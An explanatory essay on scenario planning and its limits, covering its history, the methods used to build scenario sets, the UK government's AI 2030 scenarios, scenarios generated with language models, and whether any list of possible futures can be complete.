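# Scenario planning and its limits for forecasting advanced AI

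## What is scenario planning, and what kind of error is it meant to prevent?

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for the future without relying on a single prediction. Planners describe several ways events could go, then design or test their plans against all of them. A company that builds refineries because it expects demand for oil to keep growing is in trouble if demand stalls. If its managers have also planned for a flat market, the company loses money on the failed prediction but is not ruined. Companies, armed forces and governments have used the method since the mid-twentieth century, and since 2023 several groups have applied it to advanced artificial intelligence.

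A scenario describes one way the future could go, which its author presents as possible but not necessarily likely. The few scenarios that a planning exercise keeps and works with are its scenario set. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found a good deal of common ground, despite decades of complaints from scholars in the field that nobody agrees on what the word means. Most writers mean a possible and plausible story about the future that deals with forces outside the planner's organisation and belongs to a set of real alternatives. The review drew mainly on the "intuitive logics" school that grew up around the oil company Shell, so some of the agreement may only reflect that school's shared views. Still, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing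 Uncertainty*, similarly describe present practice as working with a small number of contrasting, plausible futures without attempting prediction.

### Forecasts, contingency plans and deep uncertainty

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for an event defined precisely enough to check later. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) asked volunteers how likely Silvio Berlusconi was to leave office in Italy, by any route, before 1 January 2012. On that date, anyone could check whether he had left. "Italy's government loses its grip" might make a decent scenario, but it is too vague to score as a forecast.

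Probability forecasts are scored using two ideas, calibration and the Brier score. A well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. The Brier score is the squared distance between a probability forecast and what happened, and lower is better. Mellers and colleagues add the squared distances for both possible outcomes, that the event happens and that it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance therefore scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.5 whatever happens. Some researchers count only the squared distance for the event happening, which halves all these figures.

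A contingency plan is a response prepared in advance for a specific event, such as a hospital's procedure for a power cut. It usually assumes that everything else stays the same. A scenario combines many changes, so it can reveal problems that a list of separate emergencies would miss, such as a power cut in the same week that the roads flood and half the staff are ill.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model of how things work, or the list of possible outcomes. The definition in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, also includes disagreement about how much each outcome matters. An insurer can price house fires from long records of a well-defined event, but a government planning for machines able to do most human work has no such records, and its advisers also disagree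 about the model. According to RAND, decision makers who ignore deep uncertainty risk overconfidence, missed opportunities and policies that are "brittle to surprise". Scenario planners have mostly tried to prevent that brittleness.

### From nuclear war to oil

The method took shape in the 1950s at RAND, where the strategist Herman Kahn wrote out different ways the United States and the Soviet Union might come to nuclear war. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), Kahn used these stories to persuade the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some much better than others. The humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word "scenario", which Hollywood had dropped in favour of "screenplay", because it sounded more dignified. Spaniol and Rowland report that Kahn liked the word because it emphasised storytelling more than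 forecasting.

Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. He thought they suited cases in which military, political and psychological factors interact, and that they forced analysts to deal with details that are easy to skip in abstract discussion. To critics who thought such stories misleading, Kahn answered that the scenario is "not used as a predictive device". If a particular scenario was far from reality, he argued, the fault lay with that scenario and not with the method, and even an unrealistic one could help a discussion. This is a fair reply, but it makes the method very hard to fault, since no outcome could count against it. Kahn did admit in passing that scenarios are limited because they dramatise the possibilities they cover and may do "little or nothing" for the rest.

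In France, the philosopher and industrialist Gaston Berger was developing a similar approach from a different starting point. *La prospective* (Durance, 2012) recounts that he began to lay out his ideas in 1955, while running higher education at the education ministry. He named the approach *prospective* in a 1957 article, reviving a word that the poet François Villon had used in 1456 for the faculty of looking ahead, according to a history of the field by the French foresight association Futuribles. Berger cared about what people want as well as what may happen to them. The Spanish foundation Novia Salcedo (2008) quotes his remark that the future is increasingly also "what we would have wanted it to be". A scenario in the French tradition can therefore describe a future to aim for.

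The method reached business through Kahn. In the 1960s, the corporate planners Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Shell visited him at the Hudson Institute, the think tank he had set up after RAND. Millett writes that both changed the meaning of a scenario from a path into the future to a state of the world at some later date, however the world got there. Wilson's team attached rough probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market, but Wack refused to use probabilities because he thought they would make the scenarios look like the forecasts they were supposed to replace. Wilson later came to agree with Wack. Millett, who has run about a hundred scenario projects, mostly with probabilities, thinks they belong in the method whenever an organisation has the time and inclination to use them.

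### What Wack was after

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, the first of two articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. They work as long as tomorrow resembles today, so managers come to trust them, and they then fail just when a large change makes the managers' whole strategy obsolete. As evidence, he cited American economic forecasters, who had done quite well in more than half of the years since 1970 but had missed badly four times. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was 2.1% growth for the following year, but the economy shrank by 1.8%. Wack did not believe better forecasters would solve this, so he wanted managers to make uncertainty part of their reasoning.

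His early attempts failed, and the failures shaped his aim. In 1971 his team gave Shell's top managers four scenarios that were internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but the managers couldn't use them. The richer 1972 set included several versions of a coming disruption in oil supply. The managers who saw it appreciated it, but over the next few months no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on it.

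Wack concluded that he had been wrong to aim for a "good" document. Managers choose among the options they can see within their own mental model of the world, so their behaviour doesn't change unless that model does. His new goal was "changing the image of reality in the heads of critical decision makers".

Scenario planning is so different from prediction that Wack's team at Shell included a scenario in 1972 that none of them believed. In this scenario, which they called "three miracles", Shell's existing expansion plans succeeded, provided that explorers found very large reserves in every oil region at once, the producing countries willingly depleted their reserves to supply their customers, and no war or accident ever required spare capacity. The team included it so that managers would see what they were already assuming.

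Wack thought planners could foresee some developments, and he wanted them to separate what was still open from what had already been settled but had not yet shown its effects. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, an observer can tell that the water will reach the cities downstream some days later. By 1973 his team considered a steep rise in oil prices settled in this sense, with only its date and size in doubt, and the embargo followed that October. So although the scenarios were not meant to predict, they contained some predictions. In a passage that opens Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019), Wack gives scenarios a protective use, understanding risk, and an entrepreneurial use, finding options that nobody had noticed. He thought the entrepreneurial use was more important in the long run.

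### What people call a scenario

In 1968 Brown, a RAND author, complained that each specialist considered his own field's scenarios the real ones and everyone else's something in disguise (quoted in Spaniol and Rowland). The meaning of "scenario" has not narrowed since, and people now use the word for at least six different things.

Shell's scenarios were exploratory. Each set described several futures to show how differently things could turn out. A worst-case scenario describes a single bad future, which a planner picks to test whether an organisation would survive it. People accused Kahn of paranoia for writing so many of these, and he replied that a military planner's main responsibility is to consider how things can go wrong. Civilian planners now write them too. Futuribles describes a recent growth in scenarios of shocks and breakdowns, written to help prevent or soften a crisis, with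 little concern for whether it is probable.

A desired-future scenario, in Berger's manner, describes where people want to end up. The planner Hasan Özbekhan built such scenarios backwards, from the future to the present. If the desired future never arrives, the cause may be a failure of politics or effort, but the scenario is hardly a mistaken forecast.

In a role-played exercise, the written scenario is only the opening situation. Participants then play governments or companies, and their moves produce the rest of the story, which may surprise whoever wrote the opening. A single detailed forecast is also a story, but it presents roughly what its writers expect to happen, often with dates. AI 2027, a narrative of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, is a well-known example. Readers can fairly judge such a forecast by how well it matches events, which would be an unfair test of the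 three miracles.

Finally, a simulation run is one future that a computer calculates from a model and one set of inputs. Wack's planners worked out three simulations, in which the oil shock came before, during and after an ordinary business downturn, and the results led Shell to prepare for a worse slump than it would otherwise have expected. Analysts can now make thousands of runs, but all runs of the same model leave out the same factors.

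### Three senses of not being wrong

When planners claim that scenarios kept them from being wrong, they may mean that one of their scenarios resembled what happened. They may also mean that their probabilities were good, in that they matched the observed frequencies over many forecasts and had low Brier scores, or that the plan worked.

A planner can have a list of scenarios, accurate probabilities or a sound plan without having all three. Engineers might correctly give a river a 5% chance of flooding in any year, but if the town builds no defenses, a flood will still damage its houses. A family firm that keeps two years' expenses in the bank out of caution might survive a collapse in trade that its owners never imagined, without having listed any scenarios or estimated any probabilities. A committee might include a pandemic in its scenarios, privately think the chance is one in a million,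 and later cite the scenario as evidence that it saw the pandemic coming.

The three also need different evidence. If the scenarios were clear, anyone can check whether they included the outcome by reading them. One outcome is very little evidence about whether a probability was right, since a calibrated forecaster who gives 90% will still be wrong one time in ten and will receive the 1.62 penalty each time. Judging a plan means comparing it with what would have happened under a different plan, which nobody can observe. Including the outcome is also the easiest of the three to achieve, because a planner can always add another scenario or make the existing ones vaguer.

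Shell's 1972 scenarios included the supply disruption, but at least two-thirds of its decision centres carried on as before. Chermack and colleagues summarise two more recent studies in which scenarios and decisions became disconnected. One examined the public reports of 24 large Australian companies that had done climate scenario exercises. Most gave little detail on how the scenarios had informed their strategy, and only some reported a concrete change in investment or risk management.

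The other study followed NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose new director asked in 2005 for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected all three scenarios and wrote their own, which were closer to what they already believed. Commercial spacecraft have carried NASA astronauts since 2020. According to the researchers, the idea of the centre as a go-between was still discussed after the retreat, and it eventually led to alliances with industry and the new post of chief technologist.

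## How is a set of scenarios built?

Planners pick scenarios by hand and rarely keep more than five, though they could write a vast number. Suppose a team lists ten factors that will shape its future and gives each factor five possible values. Each combination of values describes a different future, so there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 of them. Considering each one for a minute would take more than eighteen years without a break. Building a set therefore mostly means discarding futures, and the main procedures differ in which futures they discard and why.

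### Two axes, four scenarios

The most widely used procedure builds four scenarios from two factors. According to *Scenarios: A Hero's Journey across Turbulent Systems* (Schultz, Crews and Lum, 2012), Jay Ogilvy developed it and Peter Schwartz popularised it in his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*. Planners list the factors that could affect them and choose two critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both important and hard to predict. They name two opposite extremes for each and draw the two factors as the axes of a square. Each quarter combines one extreme of each factor, and the planners write a story for it.

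A team that started with ten factors has now dropped eight because they seemed less important or easier to predict. It has also dropped every value between the extremes for the two it kept. The eight factors can return as details in the stories, but each story gives each factor only one value, so the stories don't show what would happen if those factors varied.

Planners sometimes combine two factors in one axis to avoid dropping one. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) offers the pace of AI adoption as an example of an axis, with "Rapid, equitable adoption" at one end and "Slow, uneven adoption" at the other. This axis combines speed with fairness, so it has no place for a country where AI spreads quickly but only among the rich.

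Researchers call the 2×2 matrix the standard approach, but Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found that planners interpret it in very different ways, even within the tradition that grew up around Shell. The matrix is attractive because it is simple enough for a group to sketch the four quarters in an afternoon and for everyone to remember them afterwards. Schultz, Crews and Lum report complaints that the method is binary and produces a "flatland" of futures in which nobody questions existing ideologies.

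### Combining every factor

Morphological analysis keeps all the factors for longer. Planners list the values each factor could take, form every combination and strike out the inconsistent ones. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, promoted the method from the 1940s and applied it to subjects as different as jet engines and space law. He called it "totality research" because he wanted to find all the solutions to a problem, not only the obvious ones.

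*General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) describes how Swedish defence researchers used the method after the Cold War to reconsider the country's bomb shelters. A simplified version of the analysis had six factors with three or four values each, which gave 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 2,304 combinations. The full version had ten factors and more than 500,000 combinations.

Nobody can examine 500,000 combinations one at a time, so the researchers examined pairs of values. Giving everyone the same quality of shelter, for example, contradicts building shelters only in the largest cities. Once the researchers had struck out that pair, they could delete every combination containing it. Ritchey set out the arithmetic in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (2015). With N factors of v values each, there are v^N combinations but only ½N(N − 1)v² pairs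 to judge. With five values for each factor, the two numbers grow as follows:

| Factors | Pairs of values to judge | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 150 | 625 |
| 6 | 375 | 15,625 |
| 8 | 700 | 390,625 |
| 10 | 1,125 | 9,765,625 |

With ten factors, striking out a single pair removes 5^8 = 390,625 combinations. This makes the method practical, but it also makes mistakes expensive.

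Ritchey allows three grounds for striking out a pair. The two values may contradict each other in meaning, as in the shelter example. Experience may suggest that they cannot occur together. In a Japanese study of disaster planning, for example, the team ruled out preventing earthquakes because nobody can yet do it. Finally, people may find the pair unacceptable for ethical or political reasons. Ritchey makes teams leave these objections until last so that they don't mistake an unwelcome future for an impossible one. With new technology, judgements from experience are the most likely to go wrong, because what nobody can yet do may become possible within the period the scenarios cover.

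He also warns against ruling out a pair merely because both values depend on some third factor, since the combination may still be possible. Checking pairs can also let through combinations that are impossible. A government can cut taxes and raise spending if it borrows, cut taxes without borrowing if it spends less, or raise spending without borrowing if it taxes more. Each pair is possible, but the government cannot cut taxes, raise spending and avoid borrowing all at once.

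### The British scenarios of 2023

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined workshops with morphological analysis in 2023 to write scenarios for AI in 2030. It consulted more than 70 experts and worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for the AI Safety Summit that November. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the procedure.

The team began with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: the capability of AI systems, who owns and can access them, how safe they are, how much people use them, and the geopolitical context. This grouping discarded more combinations than all the later steps together. Even if each factor had only two possible values, going from 27 factors to five would reduce the number of combinations from 2^27 (134,217,728) to 2^5 (32).

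Clustering made the job manageable, but it works only if the factors in a cluster move together. The team gave each critical uncertainty two extremes. The "higher capability" extreme combined an early form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system at least as good as people at most mental tasks, with the ability to act in the physical world, improve itself and set its own goals. A system that could improve itself but couldn't act in the physical world would fit neither extreme. The "open access" extreme combined open models with small companies and low computing needs, so an open model that a rich company had trained at enormous cost didn't fit it. GO-Science conceded that the extremes were "an unrealistically binary simplification", but accepted this to get a workable number of scenarios.

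The team then tested every extreme against every other and eliminated combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent. Five factors with two values each give 40 pairs, and ruling out any one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations. Thirteen combinations remained. The experts voted on these, and the team used the votes to choose five that seemed diverse and interesting. The team dropped the other eight, which had also passed the plausibility test, because the chosen five seemed more useful to discuss.

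GO-Science also left new British government policies out of every scenario, so that officials could test their own proposals against the set. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would require such policies, so GO-Science left out largely benign futures too, though it stressed that these were possible.

Finally, the writers restored some of the detail and scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on the five critical uncertainties:

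| Critical uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Openness of access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Level of use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Five factors with five levels each give 3,125 possible combinations, so even on this coarse scale the set covers very few of them. Half of the original 32 combinations had high global cooperation, but no scenario in the final set scores above 3 on that factor. An official who tests a policy against these scenarios therefore won't learn how it performs when governments work well together.

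GO-Science revised the set in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It made job losses a separate factor, to distinguish how widely people use AI from how AI affects employment. This sixth factor doubles the number of combinations to 64, and GO-Science again kept five scenarios. It said their likelihood was outside the scope of the work.

### When one event changes the chance of another

The consistency check in morphological analysis mostly tests whether two things can coexist. Cross-impact methods also estimate how strongly one affects the other, and in which direction. Gordon and Hayward introduced the first of these methods in 1968. For example, experts might give a dock strike a 20% chance, and a fuel shortage a 40% chance if there is a strike and a 10% chance otherwise. The overall chance of a shortage is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 16%, and half of that comes from futures with a strike. With dozens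 of events, the experts have to supply hundreds of such figures. Critics objected that expert judgements could not support such elaborate calculations.

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a simpler version from 2001 that uses no probabilities. Experts usually score how strongly each value of one factor hinders or promotes each value of another, on a scale from −3 to +3. Planners then add up the scores that each possible value receives from the values in a scenario. They call the scenario consistent if the value it gives each factor has the highest total for that factor, or ties for it.

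His example is a group of five people who can each agree with a statement, disagree or have no opinion, which gives 3^5 = 243 combinations. In one of these, Helen agrees, Max disagrees and Tom has no opinion. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so her agreement adds 3 to his score for agreeing, while Max's disagreement subtracts 2. Tom's total for agreeing is 1, compared with 0 for having no opinion and −1 for disagreeing. The scenario is inconsistent because Tom has no opinion in it, although his highest score is for agreeing.

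Only two of the 243 combinations pass. In one, nobody has an opinion, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom's and Ray's positions match in both, although neither influences the other directly. Planners who looked only for clashes between Tom and Ray would have missed this connection.

The method is useful for tracing indirect effects like this one, but it discards any future in which some factor is under pressure to change. This excludes a society halfway through an upheaval, even though real societies can spend decades in that state. Some researchers therefore follow the changes through time instead of keeping only the settled end points. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) does this by changing one factor at each step, and describes the result as "structured expert judgement", suitable for exploration and stress-testing.

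### Thousands of computed futures

When planners run thousands of simulations, the meaning of the results depends on how they chose the inputs. Suppose a country has one million electric cars, and a simple model assumes that the number grows by the same percentage every year for ten years. The country reaches ten million cars if growth is at least about 26% a year.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst assigns a probability to each growth rate, and a computer draws thousands of rates at random according to those probabilities. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs reach ten million cars, the analyst can report a 30% chance of that outcome. This is a probability forecast, but it is only as good as the model and the probabilities the analyst assigned.

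In exploratory modelling, which Steven Bankes of RAND set out in a 1993 article, the analyst tries many inputs to see what could happen, without claiming to know how likely each input is. If she tries every whole-number growth rate from 10% to 40%, 15 of the 31 runs reach ten million cars, or 48%. If she extends the range to 60%, 35 of the 51 runs do, or 69%. The share rose because she tried more high growth rates, and she learned nothing new about how many cars people will buy, so it would be a mistake to read the share of runs as a probability.

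She does learn where the threshold is. The managers of a charging company that needs ten million cars to survive now know that it is in trouble if growth stays below 26%, and they can watch for that without agreeing on how likely it is.

A chart of a thousand runs may not show which method produced it, because the methods use the same calculations within each run. They differ in whether anyone is prepared to defend the probabilities of the inputs.

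Whichever method the analyst uses, every run of the car model assumes steady growth, so no run includes a ban on petrol cars or a market where everyone who wants an electric car already has one. GO-Science's *Futures Toolkit* describes a similar limit in forecasting models. Users can vary assumptions such as economic growth, but the models rest on "a fixed view of how the overall system operates" and become less reliable as the world changes.

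### Scenarios written by machines

Filling in a cross-impact matrix takes experts a long time. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used a language model instead, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They prompted it to play five experts discussing Germany's energy transition up to 2050, and instructed it to argue and not to agree too quickly. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three possible values each, giving 3^15 = 14,348,907 combinations. It then scored how each value affects the others and gave a confidence level for every score.

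Ross and Ross used these scores in a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 pathways, each followed in five-year steps. They varied the scores more where the panel was less confident. Ross and Ross explain that the share of pathways in line with net-zero emissions rose towards 2050 because the panel's judgements implied that it would. Running more pathways would narrow the error bands around that share but wouldn't improve the judgements. Ross and Ross also acknowledge that their method looks for stable states and doesn't model a complete break with the existing system.

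A small organisation can repeat the exercise whenever conditions change. Anyone can look up the reasoning given for a score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. Human experts can also overrule the simulated ones at any stage.

Five experts played by one language model may not bring five points of view. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared economic forecasts from language models with those of the professional forecasters whom the European Central Bank surveys. The models were about as accurate, but their forecasts varied far less, even when the prompts assigned them different personas. Removing the persona descriptions did not make the forecasts less accurate.

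Using several models may not solve this. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises research which found that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and that their answers to creativity tests resemble each other more than people's do. Language models can produce many scenarios with little effort, but a set is only useful if its scenarios differ in important ways.

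*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) proposes a way to define and measure that difference. An analyst writes down the actors, what they want, which events are possible and what each event changes. A program then searches for chains of events that obey these rules, up to a maximum length. The program doesn't use a language model, because stories from language models read smoothly but often contradict themselves.

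The program also requires that the actors in each story have a reason for what they do, that the events connect, that something the organisation cares about changes, and that the ending differs from what the organisation expects.

The analyst also chooses which factors, called drivers, distinguish one future from another. Two scenarios count as different only if they end with different values for those drivers, and the diversity of a set is the number of distinct endings. The paper's simplified version of Shell's 1972 problem has two drivers, whether the oil cartel holds together and whether the region is at war. If two stories differ only in whether war breaks out before or after the cartel splits, they have the same ending, so the program keeps only one.

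This prevents anyone from padding a set with minor variations, but it can also hide differences that planners care about. In the paper's study of wars, a peace settlement and a frozen stalemate count as the same ending.

That study covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from their relations on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With at most five events per story, the program found eight of these combinations. Five pairs of countries were at war in at least one of the eight. By the start of 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs had.

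The researchers could choose the countries and write the rules with hindsight, so three out of five is less impressive than it looks. They present the result as an illustration, not a test. The scenarios' endings were also more accurate than the events leading up to them. In the scenario where only Iran and the United States are at war, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites and Iran retaliated. In the scenario for the Russian invasion, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support.

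The maximum length of a story also affected the set of endings. The wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and the United States overlapped in June 2025, but no story of five events contained both. Raising the limit to seven events increased the number of endings from eight to eleven, and the larger set included that overlap.

The researchers then applied the program to four shipping routes, each supplying a manufacturer or refiner. For the Suez Canal, the set of scenarios included a blocked canal with ships diverted around Africa, as happened when the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in March 2021. It also included a diversion with the canal open, as happened after the attacks on ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. The set did not include the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024 at Tesla, Volvo and other companies. In the model, a factory stopped only after several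 late deliveries and an empty stockroom, which took more than five events. Allowing seven events added no new endings.

The set correctly included a diversion from the Panama Canal, where drought had reduced traffic. But in the generated story, the cause was a blockage, and the ships went around the southern tip of South America. In reality, the shipping company Maersk unloaded cargo from one of its services and carried it across Panama by train. The researchers had not put a railway in the model, so no story of any length could have included one.

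## Can a list of possible futures be complete?

A list of possible futures is complete only relative to the factors someone chose to include. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives the example of a person thinking about tomorrow's weather. She considers cloud, rain, snow and sun, each either hot or cold, which makes eight possibilities. If she then remembers mist, which in this example excludes the other four, she has ten. If she thinks of humidity instead, each of the original eight splits in two and she has sixteen.

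The weather list has a gap if it omits mist, because none of its eight possibilities comes true on a misty day. If it omits humidity, it still covers a humid day, which might be hot and sunny, but someone who wants to dry laundry can't tell from the list that the air will be humid. Scenario sets have both faults. The computer model of Panama that had no railway was missing a possible route for the cargo, much as the weather list was missing mist. A 2×2 matrix that drops eight of ten factors is mostly like the list without humidity, in that it leaves out details of the futures it covers.

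Scenarios can easily cover every possibility when a factor is a number. For example, the ranges below 1%, from 1% to 3%, and above 3% include every growth rate. Covering every possibility is harder when a factor is a kind of event or actor. A list of the companies and governments that might control the most capable AI systems could always be missing one.

### Stories and regions

Most published scenarios are stories, and a detailed story is very unlikely to happen exactly as written. If a story contains 20 details, each with a 90% chance of coming true if the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole story is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If each detail has a 70% chance, which is still generous for a long-range scenario, the figure falls to about 0.08%. Each story describes only one possible future, so adding more stories still leaves out nearly all the others.

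A region is a class of futures with boundaries, such as every future in which a country's demand for electricity grows by more than 3% a year until 2035. A list of regions is complete if it leaves no gaps, but the regions must also not overlap for each future to belong to exactly one. The list "low growth", "high growth" and "a boom in data centres" has both a gap and an overlap. Moderate growth without a boom fits none of the three descriptions, and a future in which a boom causes high growth fits two.

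The four quarters of a 2×2 matrix fill the square, but planners usually don't fix where one quarter stops and the next begins, and their story for each quarter describes only one point in it. A plan that works in the story may fail elsewhere in the same quarter. For example, an electricity company whose story has demand growing by 4% a year because of data centres in one county might plan a single large power line. If the same growth came from electric heating in every town, the company would need to upgrade thousands of local networks instead, even though both futures are in the region where demand grows by more than 3% a year.

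### Adding "none of the above"

Any list becomes complete once "none of the above" is added. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) builds this entry into a formal theory of choice. In its simplest example, a person can take two actions, and either action might have either of two known outcomes. There are 2² = 4 combinations, each giving one outcome for each action. Adding "none of the above" as a third outcome makes 3² = 9 combinations, and the list is now complete by definition. But in five of the nine, at least one action leads to something the person cannot describe.

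Suppose she then discovers a new outcome and keeps "none of the above" for whatever remains. There are now 4² = 16 combinations, and seven of them are only partly describable, which is more than before. She need not feel more ignorant, though. Karni and Vierø point out that each newly discovered region of the Earth left fewer to find, whereas the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA opened up new fields.

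Nobody can plan a specific response to an outcome they can't describe, but they can still prepare in a general way, as the family firm did by keeping two years' expenses in the bank. In Karni and Vierø's theory, people attach a value to the unknown, and those who fear it act more cautiously if they think they may well encounter it. How much caution makes sense therefore depends on the probability they assign to "none of the above", and experimental evidence suggests that people assign it too little.

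### "All other problems"

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with a fault tree for a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) later summarised the experiments. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

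The researchers showed two more groups of students trees with three of the named branches removed. They told everyone in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. If the students had allowed for what was missing, they would have added the whole share that the first group gave the removed branches to "all other problems". The researchers also ran the test on professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

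| Group and removed branches | Share of failures removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if fully adjusted | "Other" as estimated | Part of the missing share moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 39.0% | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 53.3% | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 38.1% | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

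Most of the missing share went to the branches people could still see. In the first student group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved two and a half times as much of the missing share when the same branches were gone. There were only 29 mechanics, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

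In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. This may matter more for planners than the first result, because a team with a short list of dangers could underestimate the total danger as well as the part it left out.

These experiments compared people's answers with those of others who saw the full tree, not with a count of real breakdowns. Students might also have reasonably assumed that the diagram included the main causes. Readers of an official scenario set may assume the same, often with less reason. The researchers removed only causes that most drivers know about, so the experiments show that people neglect things they could have remembered, but can't show how many possibilities nobody has thought of.

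### Alternatives nobody has thought of

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford took up that harder problem in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often reach a theory by ruling out every candidate explanation but one. This is reliable only if the right explanation was among the candidates. The physicist Pierre Duhem had raised the difficulty about a century earlier. Konstantinou (2022), in notes on Stanford's *The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, quotes Duhem's question: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

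Stanford used historical cases because a merely imaginable hypothesis is easy to dismiss. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that later scientists accepted, even though the evidence at the time supported those alternatives about as well as the accepted theory. Darwin, for instance, thought that the body's organs shed tiny particles, which collected in the reproductive organs and passed to the next generation. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both had grown from the same inherited material. Stanford concluded from this pattern that present scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

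Some philosophers who believe that successful theories are roughly true reply that the parts of old theories that made them successful often survived in the new ones. If so, someone who missed an alternative could still be partly right.

Planners who rule out implausible combinations and keep the rest are also reasoning by elimination, so they can't end up with a future that was never on their list. Stanford's argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that one of four stories must come true. But his evidence comes from fundamental science, so it can't be used to estimate how often planners miss an important future or to find what a particular list leaves out. The argument applies to most scenarios because they are largely about causes. It doesn't affect a list such as growth below 3% and growth of 3% or more, which covers every growth rate whatever the cause.

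### What to do after finding a gap

Suppose a planner who uses probabilities discovers a possibility that she had missed. The standard Bayesian account of learning is little help. It describes how evidence rules out some possibilities and raises the probabilities of others, but a possibility that was never on the list has no probability to raise. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this case. One of their examples is Columbus, who could have considered sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent. When someone becomes aware of such an outcome, they argued, the old possibilities should give up probability in proportion to their size. If P is a person's probability before the discovery and P₊ the probability after it, then for any two of the old, mutually exclusive possibilities A and B:

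P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

In Mahtani's weather example, the person gives cold rain a 40% chance and cold snow 10%. If she remembers mist and gives it 20%, her other figures shrink by a fifth, to 32% and 8%, and cold rain is still four times as likely as cold snow. The rule doesn't determine the figure for mist, though. She could choose 1% or 60% and still follow it.

Mahtani also shows that the rule can give the wrong answer. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads 50% and the lion 50%. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side, so you give Stonehenge 20%. The rule would cut heads and the lion to 40% each. But the coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 50% and only the lion should fall, to 30%.

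In another of her examples, you are staying in a flat and hear singing from the shower. You think there is a 50% chance that the singer is the landlord and a 50% chance that it is Bob, the only tenant you know of. Then you realize there may be a second tenant. Here it seems natural to lower both probabilities. The two cases have the same formal structure, so the right adjustment must depend on what else you know about coins and flats.

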